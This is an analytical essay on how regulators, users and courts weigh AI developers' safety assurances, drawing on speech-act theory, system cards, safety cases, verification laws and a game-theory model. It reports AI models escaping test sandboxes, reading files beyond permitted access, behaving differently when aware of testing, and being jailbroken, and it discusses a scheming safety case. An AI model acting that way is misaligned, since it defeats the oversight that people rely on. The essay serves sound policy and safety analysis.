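# Trust in AI developers' safety assurances among regulators, users and courts

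## What a safety assurance is and what it means to accept one

A safety assurance is a developer's statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the developer's handling of it, is acceptably safe, made for others to rely on. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make such statements when they release a model. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write software and now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The harms at issue range from a model giving one person bad advice to it helping with a biological weapon or working against the people running it.

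Few people who receive a safety assurance can check it. The developer holds the model, picks many of the tests and usually runs them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Users, regulators and judges mostly have the company's word to go on, and each must decide how far to rely on it. People faced the same problem with medicines, bridges and banks long before AI. Much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from the philosophy of language.

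### Words, acts and effects

The British philosopher J. L. Austin supplied that vocabulary in his 1955 Harvard lectures, published after his death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin objected to the assumption that sentences mainly serve to describe the world, truly or falsely. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding are entering a marriage, not reporting one. Austin started from special cases like this but went on to treat nearly all speech as action, and he separated three acts that a speaker commonly performs at once. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as asserting, warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as convincing or alarming someone.

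Suppose a mechanic returns a car and says "The brakes are fine." The locutionary act is saying that sentence about the brakes. The illocutionary act depends on the circumstances. The mechanic is reporting a professional finding if the statement follows an inspection, but only guessing if it follows a glance through the window. The perlocutionary effects are that the customer feels relieved, pays and perhaps drives down a mountain road.

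Uptake is the hearer's recognition of what kind of act an utterance is. A friend who says "I'll be there at six" may be promising or predicting, and a hearer who takes the prediction for a promise will feel wronged if the friend's train is late. Austin thought that some acts fail altogether without uptake. If a swimmer takes a warning shout for a greeting, the person shouting has not warned them. Uptake matters for AI developers because hearers can take a sentence like "we will test every new model" as either a promise or a prediction.

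An utterance must also meet certain conditions, which Austin called felicity conditions, to succeed as the act it purports to be. A wedding guest who pronounces two strangers married has not married them, because the guest lacks the standing to do it. Austin called this kind of failure, in which the act is not performed, a misfire. In an abuse, the act is performed but insincerely, as when someone promises to repay a loan with no intention of repaying it. The lender can still hold the borrower to that promise. Similarly, an AI company may lack the authority to certify its own product, or it may promise a safeguard that it does not mean to build. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, put more weight on the speaker's beliefs and intentions and less on social convention. Choosing between the two accounts is difficult when the speaker is a company, whose documents have dozens of writers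 and no single set of beliefs and intentions behind them, and even more difficult when the speaker is a machine.

Austin also sorted illocutionary acts into rough families, two of which are useful here. Verdictives, such as grading, estimating or acquitting, deliver a finding. Commissives, such as promising and guaranteeing, commit the speaker to a course of action. A safety assurance often does both in one sentence, which is one reason people disagree about whether a developer has broken a promise or only been mistaken.

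### Understanding, accepting, relying

A landlord tells a new tenant that the gas boiler is safe. Uptake occurs when the tenant recognises this as an assurance rather than small talk or a hope, and it can occur whether or not the boiler is safe. The tenant accepts the assurance by treating it as true when making a decision, such as whether to sign the lease. Acceptance does not require belief, since a tenant with private doubts may still sign on the assumption that the boiler is safe. Reliance begins when the tenant sleeps in the flat with the boiler running, because a false assurance could then kill someone. The assurance is warranted if there is good enough reason to think it true, such as a recent inspection, whether or not the tenant has heard of it.

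Whether someone relies on a product is a separate question from whether they accept an assurance about it, and from whether that assurance is warranted or true. A tenant with nowhere else to live may rely on the boiler without accepting anything the landlord says about it, and an office worker whose employer has built an AI model into the job is in much the same position. A journalist may accept a developer's claim and repeat it in print without ever using the product. A warranted assurance can also be false, for example if a competent inspector missed a crack. The number of people using a model is therefore poor evidence of how many accept what its developer says about it, and no evidence that they are right to accept it.

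If the landlord has an excellent inspection certificate and never shows it to the tenant, the landlord is justified in giving the assurance, but it is much less clear that the tenant is justified in accepting it. Much of the disagreement over AI developers' assurances comes from this difference, because some of a company's best evidence is in internal records that outsiders never see.

Trust differs from trustworthiness in the same way that accepting an assurance differs from the assurance being warranted. Trust is the hearer's attitude of depending on someone and expecting them to deserve it. Trustworthiness is a quality of the speaker, and consists roughly of competence in the matter at hand, honesty about it and consistency in keeping commitments. An advertising campaign can increase trust in a company without making the company more trustworthy. Trust is also more specific than goodwill,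 since someone may trust a company to count its test failures correctly but not to decide how many failures are too many. It differs from reliance because it can be betrayed. A driver who relies on a bridge can be betrayed by an engineer who lied about it, but not by the bridge itself.

### The forms an assurance takes

Developers give safety assurances in several forms, some much more binding than others. The least binding is the marketing line. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a model "that we've made safe for general use", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic supported the claim by saying that hackers had tried to get past the safeguards and none had succeeded, according to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*. But the phrase gives no measure of safety and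 no level that the model must reach. Three days after the launch, Mowshowitz recounted, the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model over a jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards. Even then it was hard to say that the line had been false, because nobody had said how much resistance "safe" required. A marketing line arguably commits a developer to little more than having some basis for the claim and not knowing it to be untrue.

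A system card is a document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. By publishing one, the developer commits to its accuracy and, less clearly, to its completeness. The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes a fair number of findings unfavorable to Anthropic. It discloses that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that it exploited a flaw during an outside partner's test to read files beyond its permitted environment. A card can still mislead through what it emphasizes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which covers the earlier Mythos 5 card, found that Anthropic had reported declines in safety inconspicuously, under a reassuring headline. It also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

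A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds concerns a model that could replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Such a framework commits the developer to a procedure but does not establish whether any given model is safe. The developer also wrote the rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the company's thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic has less freedom with a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union.

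A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The August report comes close to one. Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, rests on eight numbered claims, some with subclaims, and ends with a list of limitations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial of the format, concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with a review by METR, an independent evaluation group. Anyone who makes a safety case is committed to every step, so a critic can attack one step and show which other claims fail if it is wrong.

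A promise about future conduct can appear in any of these documents or on its own. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that under its policy "we commit to regularly evaluate our models" against catastrophic risk thresholds and to publish the findings. A promise is neither true nor false when made, so a company can break it later without having misstated a fact. Even if the company fully keeps the promise, the model may still prove dangerous.

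### A worked example: "low" risk from Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, together with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. It judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the September card for the previous version, Anthropic had described the threat as a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that can act on its own and hide what it does. Such a model might take actions that substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The "low" rating covers only that danger, so a model could receive it even if it made mistakes every day.

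Part of the assurance consists of test results. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 tried to access files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Claims like these are either true or false, and someone with access to the model could check them by repeating the test.

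They are also harder to interpret than they look, because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested. The new models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic conceded that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for test awareness that shaped an actual choice. It scored 43% of its audit transcripts as showing such awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the 3.1%.

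The word "low" is a verdict (what Austin called a verdictive), and no formula derives it from the percentages. In a correction of June 25 to the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) changed the grade in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body. In August the company raised the grade to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later explained that it had raised the grade because it was more uncertain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. So Mythos 5, with 39% on the sandbox test, had a better grade in June than Mythos 5.2 had in November with 3.1%. The grades may be consistent, since they draw on much more than one test, but a hearer who accepts the numbers still needs a reason to accept the verdict.

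For Mythos 5.2, the company argued from what had changed since its August report. It found the model better at covert action, but not by enough to defeat the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It acknowledged that two subclaims had weakened and left most of the rest unchanged. In a later review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, tentatively agreed that the risk remained low. But he worried that this method could let the company keep an argument that was no longer credible by dismissing each small change in turn, and he described such threshold judgements as ultimately "a function of vibes".

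One of the eight claims in the August report is that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. This claim holds only while someone is monitoring for such harm. A company that calls the risk low on this basis and keeps selling the model gives its audience reason to expect that it will keep monitoring and revise the rating if the facts change. That promise is only implied, and whether it binds the company depends on whether the audience takes it as a commitment, which may vary between audiences.

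A user needs to know whether the verdict covers their intended use, and mostly it does not. Someone about to let the model work on a company database wants to know how often it deletes the wrong thing, which a grade for catastrophic risk does not measure. Most users will also use Fable, not Mythos. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic tells them that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. They would need to know what those safeguards block and how often they fail.

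A regulator needs the reasoning as well as the result, including the definition of the threat, the tests and, above all, what finding would have changed the grade. Outside confirmation would help, and the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR did some outside testing. But people can easily mistake a tester's involvement for an endorsement. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 concerned the automation of AI research, and METR noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

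A judge usually considers an assurance after something has gone wrong, and needs to know what the company knew when it gave the assurance, whom it was addressing, what a reasonable person would have understood it to be committing to, and whether the person suing relied on it. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for accelerating AI research. thezvi noted that a day after the release, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since the policy applies where the company observes or expects a given acceleration, but an investor who had read only the card might well have come away with a different impression.

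There are four main views of when a developer's safety assurance deserves acceptance. The first is that it does when a person or body with recognised authority over the question has given or endorsed it. The second is that it does when people other than the developer can check the evidence and it supports the assurance. The third is that it does when the developer will face serious consequences, in court or elsewhere, if the assurance proves false. The fourth is that hearers should discount it heavily whatever its form, because a company with a product to sell would say much the same whether or not the product was safe.

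## The view that acceptance rests on recognised authority

In cricket, a batsman is out when the umpire says "out". Austin used this example to show that a verdict can be wrong and still take effect. Even if the umpire misjudged the ball, the decision is final and the batsman has to leave the field. A fielder who shouts "out" at the same moment may have had a better view, but the shout has no effect because the rules don't give fielders the power to dismiss a batsman.

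Having the standing to give a verdict is therefore separate from getting it right. Austin allowed that a verdict may be "official or unofficial", so the fielder has given one too, and it might sway the umpire. But the speaker's authority is a felicity condition only for an official verdict. People who hold the first view of safety assurances think a hearer should look for this kind of authority.

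When a developer declares its own model below a risk threshold, the verdict is official inside the company, since under the company's own policy it helps decide which safeguards the model needs. Outside the company, it has no more force than any interested party's claim. Tennis players without an umpire also make the calls on their own side of the net, and they accept this because the opponent can usually see where the ball landed and a player who cheats soon runs out of partners. People outside an AI company mostly cannot check its verdict in this way. When Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 and its securities filing a day later seemed to give different verdicts on the same threshold, there was no independent authority to decide which one stood.

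### Why the public needs someone to vouch for AI

Most people would not know how to check an AI model, even if a developer gave them full access to it. They are in the same position as airline passengers, who board because they assume that engineers and officials have inspected the engines and would have grounded an unsafe aircraft. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) built a theory of public trust in AI on this reliance on others.

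Knowles and Richards began with a standard account of trust, which other researchers had adapted from a model of trust between colleagues. In this account, a person forms a belief about how able, well-meaning and principled the other party is, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards argued that members of the public get stuck at every stage. They lack the expertise to judge an AI system, and often do not know that they are dealing with one, as when a bank uses a system to score loan applications. They cannot weigh a risk that they do not understand, and they have little choice about accepting it because the bank has already made that decision for them. The developer therefore loses no sales when they distrust the system, and faces no market pressure to improve.

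If people cannot judge AI systems one at a time, they need something else to trust. Knowles and Richards drew on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had studied how people come to trust large impersonal systems such as medicine. Patients trust that the medical system has ways of keeping out bad doctors, so they do not investigate each one. Knowles and Richards argued that the public can likewise trust only "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement that sets and enforces rules for AI companies, not the companies themselves.

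Such an institution needs signs that outsiders can recognise, such as a doctor's white coat. It also needs norms, visible penalties for members who break them, and people with the power to impose those penalties, who must themselves be subject to checks. The public learns about all this from the conduct of the institution's representatives, which Giddens and others call facework. A pharmacist who refuses a suspicious prescription, for example, is doing facework for the system of medicines control.

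On this view, documents such as system cards should be written for auditors who have the skill to understand them and the legal power to act on them. Everyone else benefits from knowing that auditors could check. Other researchers had compared AI documentation to the nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubted that the public could interpret it and thought that the public did not need to. In their view, explaining a model's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that ordinary people have to judge the model. They also wanted auditors to build up a stock of decisions about particular systems, like case law, so that they would treat similar systems alike.

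Knowles and Richards did not test their theoretical argument empirically. Their premise that the public are subject to AI and not users of it is also out of date. About a billion people were using AI by February 2026, according to Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). Many of them chose to use a chatbot and could stop, but they still cannot inspect it, so the main premise holds.

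The theory implies that a 200-page system card may serve its purpose even if hardly any users read it, but only if a qualified outsider has access to the facts and the power to act on them. Knowles and Richards held that companies' certificates for their own products were not enough to secure public trust, and that large numbers of them would damage it.

### How the law can appoint an umpire

A developer can gain some official recognition in the European Union by signing a code of practice. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models and lets them show that they comply by following an approved code. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 and endorsed it soon afterwards. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies and can expect more requests for information.

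A company that signs the code promises to follow it, but its signature is not a verdict on any model, and if it then ignores the code it has demonstrated nothing. Under the law, the Commission has agreed in advance what it will count as a way of meeting the duties. The AI Act gives more weight to formal European standards, once they exist. A company that follows those standards will have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming that it complies.

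Several American proposals would give the standing to an outside body instead, usually called an independent verification organization. At the panel where Clare spoke, Shana Mansbach of Fathom, a think tank that has promoted the idea, proposed that governments should define outcomes, such as child safety, and authorise competing private bodies to test whether AI systems achieve them. A developer whose system passed would gain a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care. Normally, a person who sues a company for negligence has to prove that it was careless. Under this presumption, the court would start by assuming that the company had taken due care, and the injured person would have to rebut that. An early California version, SB 813, would have offered certified companies protection from some liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

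The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, proposes a licensing scheme for organisations that verify AI systems. An applicant tells the state's attorney general which risks it wants to cover and how it would define acceptable mitigation of each, with measurable targets. The attorney general may license it after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. Developers need not seek verification. But if a verified system injures someone, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable, provided the verification was in force at the time and covered the risk that caused the injury. The injured person can overturn the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases.

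A verifier's approval would therefore change the developer's position even if the verifier had got the answer wrong, which a developer's own assurance cannot do. Like an umpire's call under video review, the approval would stand unless the evidence clearly showed a mistake. It would also apply only to the subject the verifier had examined, so a finding on child safety would not help a developer whose model had carried out a cyberattack.

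States had adopted parts of this scheme by late 2026. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described an Illinois statute as the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits. CIO Dive reported that California's governor signed a version of SB 813 in September, along with a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors. California's scheme is voluntary for developers. Verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. In Congress, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under that bill, a federal official would license and oversee the verifiers (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).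 Fathom noted with approval that the government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work did not hold up in practice.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, outside evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its most advanced models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

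The leaked Anthropic draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called licensing the bare minimum for an auditing scheme. Without it, Bullock argued, auditors would compete to offer labs the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. But Bullock thought the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

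Unlike a register, which only lists who is offering to do the work, a licence records that a public official has judged the holder fit to do it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, had recommended that developers engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator". The company's draft bill gave the developer considerable say over who counted as qualified. This matters because the evaluator's findings could have serious consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that an evaluator the developer chose would probably be the government's only means of seeing inside the company.

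Anthropic made some concessions within days. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that the company wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said Anthropic would propose requirements for evaluators, including measures to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient one, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов по безопасности* (2026).

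### A game between users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a version of Bullock's worry about incentives. The model has three groups of players. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or do not. Developers build either safely, which costs more, or unsafely. Regulators either enforce the rules, which also costs money, or cut corners. These regulators can be private audit firms as well as government agencies. Players in each group tend to copy those who are doing better.

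The payoffs in the table use Alalawi and colleagues' numbers for cheap regulation, on the assumption that an unsafe system harms a user half as much as a safe one benefits them.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
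| Trusts | Unsafe | Cuts corners | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| Does not trust | Safe or unsafe | Either | 0 | −0.5 if safe, 0 if unsafe | −0.5 if enforcing, 0 if not |

In every situation, the regulator does better by cutting corners. Enforcement costs 0.5, punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5, and the regulator earns its 4 from adoption either way. So regulators gradually stop enforcing. For a developer, the advantage of building safely over building unsafely is

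−0.5 + 1.5*xz*,

where *x* is the share of users who trust, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce, and 1.5 is the penalty for being caught. As *z* falls to zero, the penalty drops out of the sum and safe development no longer pays. A penalty a hundred times larger would not help, because nobody would be imposing it. Users gain from trusting only while more than a third of developers build safely, so in the end they stop trusting too. If unsafe AI is still of some benefit to users, they end up trusting it, but it remains unsafe and unregulated.

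Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government pays regulators a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. Once enforcement has made developers behave, regulators have few left to catch and earn little, so they relax and unsafe development returns. In simulations with 100 players in each group, the reward produced a mixture of safe and unsafe development when even unsafe AI was of some use to users, but no trust developed when unsafe AI harmed them.

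In the second remedy, users can see each regulator's reputation, and trust a system only if its regulator has a good one. A regulator that cuts corners now loses the 4 it would have earned from adoption. If all developers are building safely, its advantage from enforcing is

−0.5 + 4*x*,

which is positive once more than an eighth of users trust in this conditional way. With cheap regulation, the simulations reached full trust, enforcement and safe development. Trust sustained safe conduct, in other words, when users could tell effective regulators from ineffective ones.

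When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, a regulator without extra rewards lost money by enforcing even if every user trusted it, and conditional trust was no longer enough. They considered high costs plausible for advanced AI because testing it requires expensive computing power and scarce experts, and they recommended public funding for both.

The model gives each player only two options and leaves out much of the race between developers. It also assumes that regulators' reputations are public and deserved, which is the hardest thing to arrange in practice. Its most useful lesson for the American bills is that the second remedy works because a lax regulator loses income when users stay away. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, so a strict evaluator might lose income instead. Evaluators would have a financial reason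 to be strict only if users, insurers or judges shunned models that a lax evaluator had passed, and if this cost the developer more than a strict audit would have.

### Authority without a real check

The obvious objection is that people may accept an assurance because its source looks authoritative, even if nobody has properly checked the claim. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American regulators had officially recognised certain credit-rating agencies and used their ratings in financial rules. Those agencies, paid mainly by the sellers of the securities they rated, gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Many investors had treated the grade as a reason not to investigate further. Official recognition did not prevent this, so a licence of the kind Bullock wanted may be necessary but is unlikely to be enough.

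Mansbach expects competition among verifiers to raise standards, and compares them, with some reservations, to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on many electrical goods. Bullock predicts nearly the opposite for unlicensed auditors. Who is right probably depends on whether developers' customers and insurers can recognise rigour and insist on it. If they can't, verifiers will compete on leniency instead.

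A check can also be uninformative when everyone involved is sincere. Clare told the panel that existing tests are narrow and quickly go out of date. A licensed verifier could therefore follow its plan faithfully and still learn little about the model. The attorney general's signature would give the verifier genuine authority, but evidence is needed to show whether its criteria are any good.

The Ohio bill has some protection against superficial checks. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind verification was meant to prevent, though the attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. Verifiers would also report their overall results every year. But a verifier could change its methods as soon as it gave written notice, and the attorney general would have six months to object. The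 first person injured by a badly checked system would also probably face the full presumption, because the verification would still have been in force on the day of the injury.

Knowles and Richards warned that companies might use documentation to whitewash AI, and wanted authorities to announce when they had found a harmful system and stopped its use. Outsiders have little reason to think a certifier would refuse an applicant if it has never refused one.

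People who cannot judge a model can probably still judge a regulator. There are far fewer regulators than models, and journalists can report a regulator's refusals, mistakes and defeats in court without understanding how any model works. Alalawi and colleagues gave academics and commentators much the same role. But a reputation of this sort takes years to build, and the new American verifiers have not had that time. California's scheme does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

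## The view that acceptance should follow evidence others can check

Those who hold the second view think people should accept an AI developer's safety assurance only as far as outsiders can test it, however eminent the person giving or endorsing it. A new verifier with no track record can still publish its evidence and let others look for mistakes, and supporters of this view want AI developers to do the same.

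Brundage, Avin and colleagues set out this view in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), when many AI companies were publishing ethics principles but outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company was living up to a principle such as fairness. The paper called on companies to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people could support or undermine with evidence. "Our model is safe" is too vague to check, but outsiders with access to the model and the list of requests could check a claim such as "The model refused 97 of the 100 requests on this list." The paper asked for enough evidence to show whether a claim was likely to be true, not for mathematical proof.

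The case for this view is that a claim earns credit by surviving tests that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Suppose a hearer starts out thinking that a developer's claim is equally likely to be true or false. Developers with a true claim always make it, and developers with a false one make it nine times in ten, through optimism or self-interest. Outside testers never reject a true claim, and they expose a share *d* of the false ones. When the hearer meets a claim that nobody has exposed, the chance that it is true is

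1 / (1 + 0.9(1 − *d*)).

If nobody can test the claim, *d*, the share of false claims that testing would expose, is zero, and the chance that the claim is true is about 53%, hardly higher than before the developer made it. If testing would expose 80% of false claims, a claim that passes has an 85% chance of being true. If testing would expose only 10%, the chance is 55%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "outside experts tested the model" may mean a great deal or almost nothing. Evaluation awareness lowers *d*, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

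### Making claims checkable

Brundage and colleagues described ten mechanisms for making claims easier to check. Some were institutional, such as audits by a third party with no stake in the result. Others were software, such as audit trails, which log the main steps in building and running a system and would let a regulator trace the cause of a self-driving car crash. The rest concerned hardware. For example, if a company measured precisely how much computing power each project used, outsiders could check its claim that it used a tenth of its computing power for safety research.

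Several of the ten have since become practice. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers now routinely use red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic used interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to measure test awareness in Mythos 5.2. Incident sharing has spread less evenly. European law requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues found no standard, compulsory channel for reporting them in the United States.

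Third-party auditing exists in a weak form. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments where appropriate to confirm safety claims and add expertise. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2020 report, found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. When developers did give assessors greater access, they could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper still listed information about how a company allocates its computing power among the things auditors ought to receive.

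The follow-up proposed four levels of assurance to show how much an auditor had taken on trust. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and nobody yet has the methods for the top two. Brundage and colleagues also wanted audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true, which can happen within days.

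### How a safety case works

A safety case is meant to explain why a system is safe enough, which test results alone do not do. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to the most advanced models.

A safety case starts with a top claim about how safe the system is and in what setting. Subclaims are smaller statements that together are supposed to establish the top claim. The evidence includes test results, records and expert judgements. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports each subclaim and why the subclaims, if true, are enough to establish the top claim. A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate a step in this reasoning if it proved justified. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise.

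In a sketch for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues defined unacceptable risk as an annual chance of one in ten million or more that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a simpler example, suppose a doctors' surgery wants a model to draft replies to patients' emails about appointments, and a receptionist will read every draft before sending it. The main danger is that a patient who mentions chest pain gets an appointment in three weeks. The top claim is that, with this version of the model and these checks, no more than 1 email in 100,000 will result in an urgent patient getting a routine reply. The figures in the table are invented.

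| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 email in 500 describes urgent symptoms | Doctors read 10,000 old emails and found 12 | Patients may email about urgent problems more often once replies come quickly |
| The model drafts a routine reply to at most 1 in 20 urgent emails | It did so for 8 of 400 test emails written by doctors | Real patients describe symptoms more vaguely than doctors do |
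| Receptionists miss at most 1 in 10 of those wrong drafts | They missed 4 of the 100 that the surgery planted in a trial | After months of good drafts, they may stop reading closely |

Each subclaim allows for a worse rate than the evidence showed, because a small sample can look better than the truth. The argument then multiplies the three rates:

1/500 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

The multiplication has its own defeater, because it assumes that receptionists catch the model's real mistakes as often as they caught the planted ones. An email vague enough to fool the model may also fool a tired receptionist. If receptionists missed half of the real mistakes, the rate would be 1 in 20,000, five times the limit, even though every test result in the table was accurate. The top claim can also be challenged for what it omits, such as a draft that reveals one patient's details to another.

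The surgery could address the doubt about receptionists by testing them on drafts that the model actually got wrong. It could also change the system, perhaps by having a nurse read every email that mentions pain. If some doubt remains, the surgery should explain in the case why it accepts it. If the developer replaces the model, the second subclaim is unsupported until someone repeats the tests.

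This layout lets people criticise the parts they know about. A patients' group with no knowledge of language models could still challenge the first and third rows.

### An outside review of a real safety case

Google DeepMind opened itself to this kind of criticism in 2025 when it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini had failed tests of these abilities. Barrett and colleagues then spent about four person-months looking for faults in the safety case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

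The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, or explained in any detail which staff would use the model and for what. They challenged the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, fell short of their own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

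None of this showed that Gemini was dangerous. DeepMind may have meant the case as research, while the reviewers judged it by the standard they would expect for a deployment decision. But they could challenge the premise about human oversight only because DeepMind had written it down. A model card that reported the same tests and called the risk low would have given them much less to examine.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and reason from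 its test results. They warn that this could produce "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

This view is hard to put into practice if judging a model's safety requires knowing how it was developed. Outsiders with access to a finished model can repeat a test on it, but to check the months of decisions that produced it, they depend on the company's records, which are mostly confidential.

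### "Acceptably safe" and "no less safe than before"

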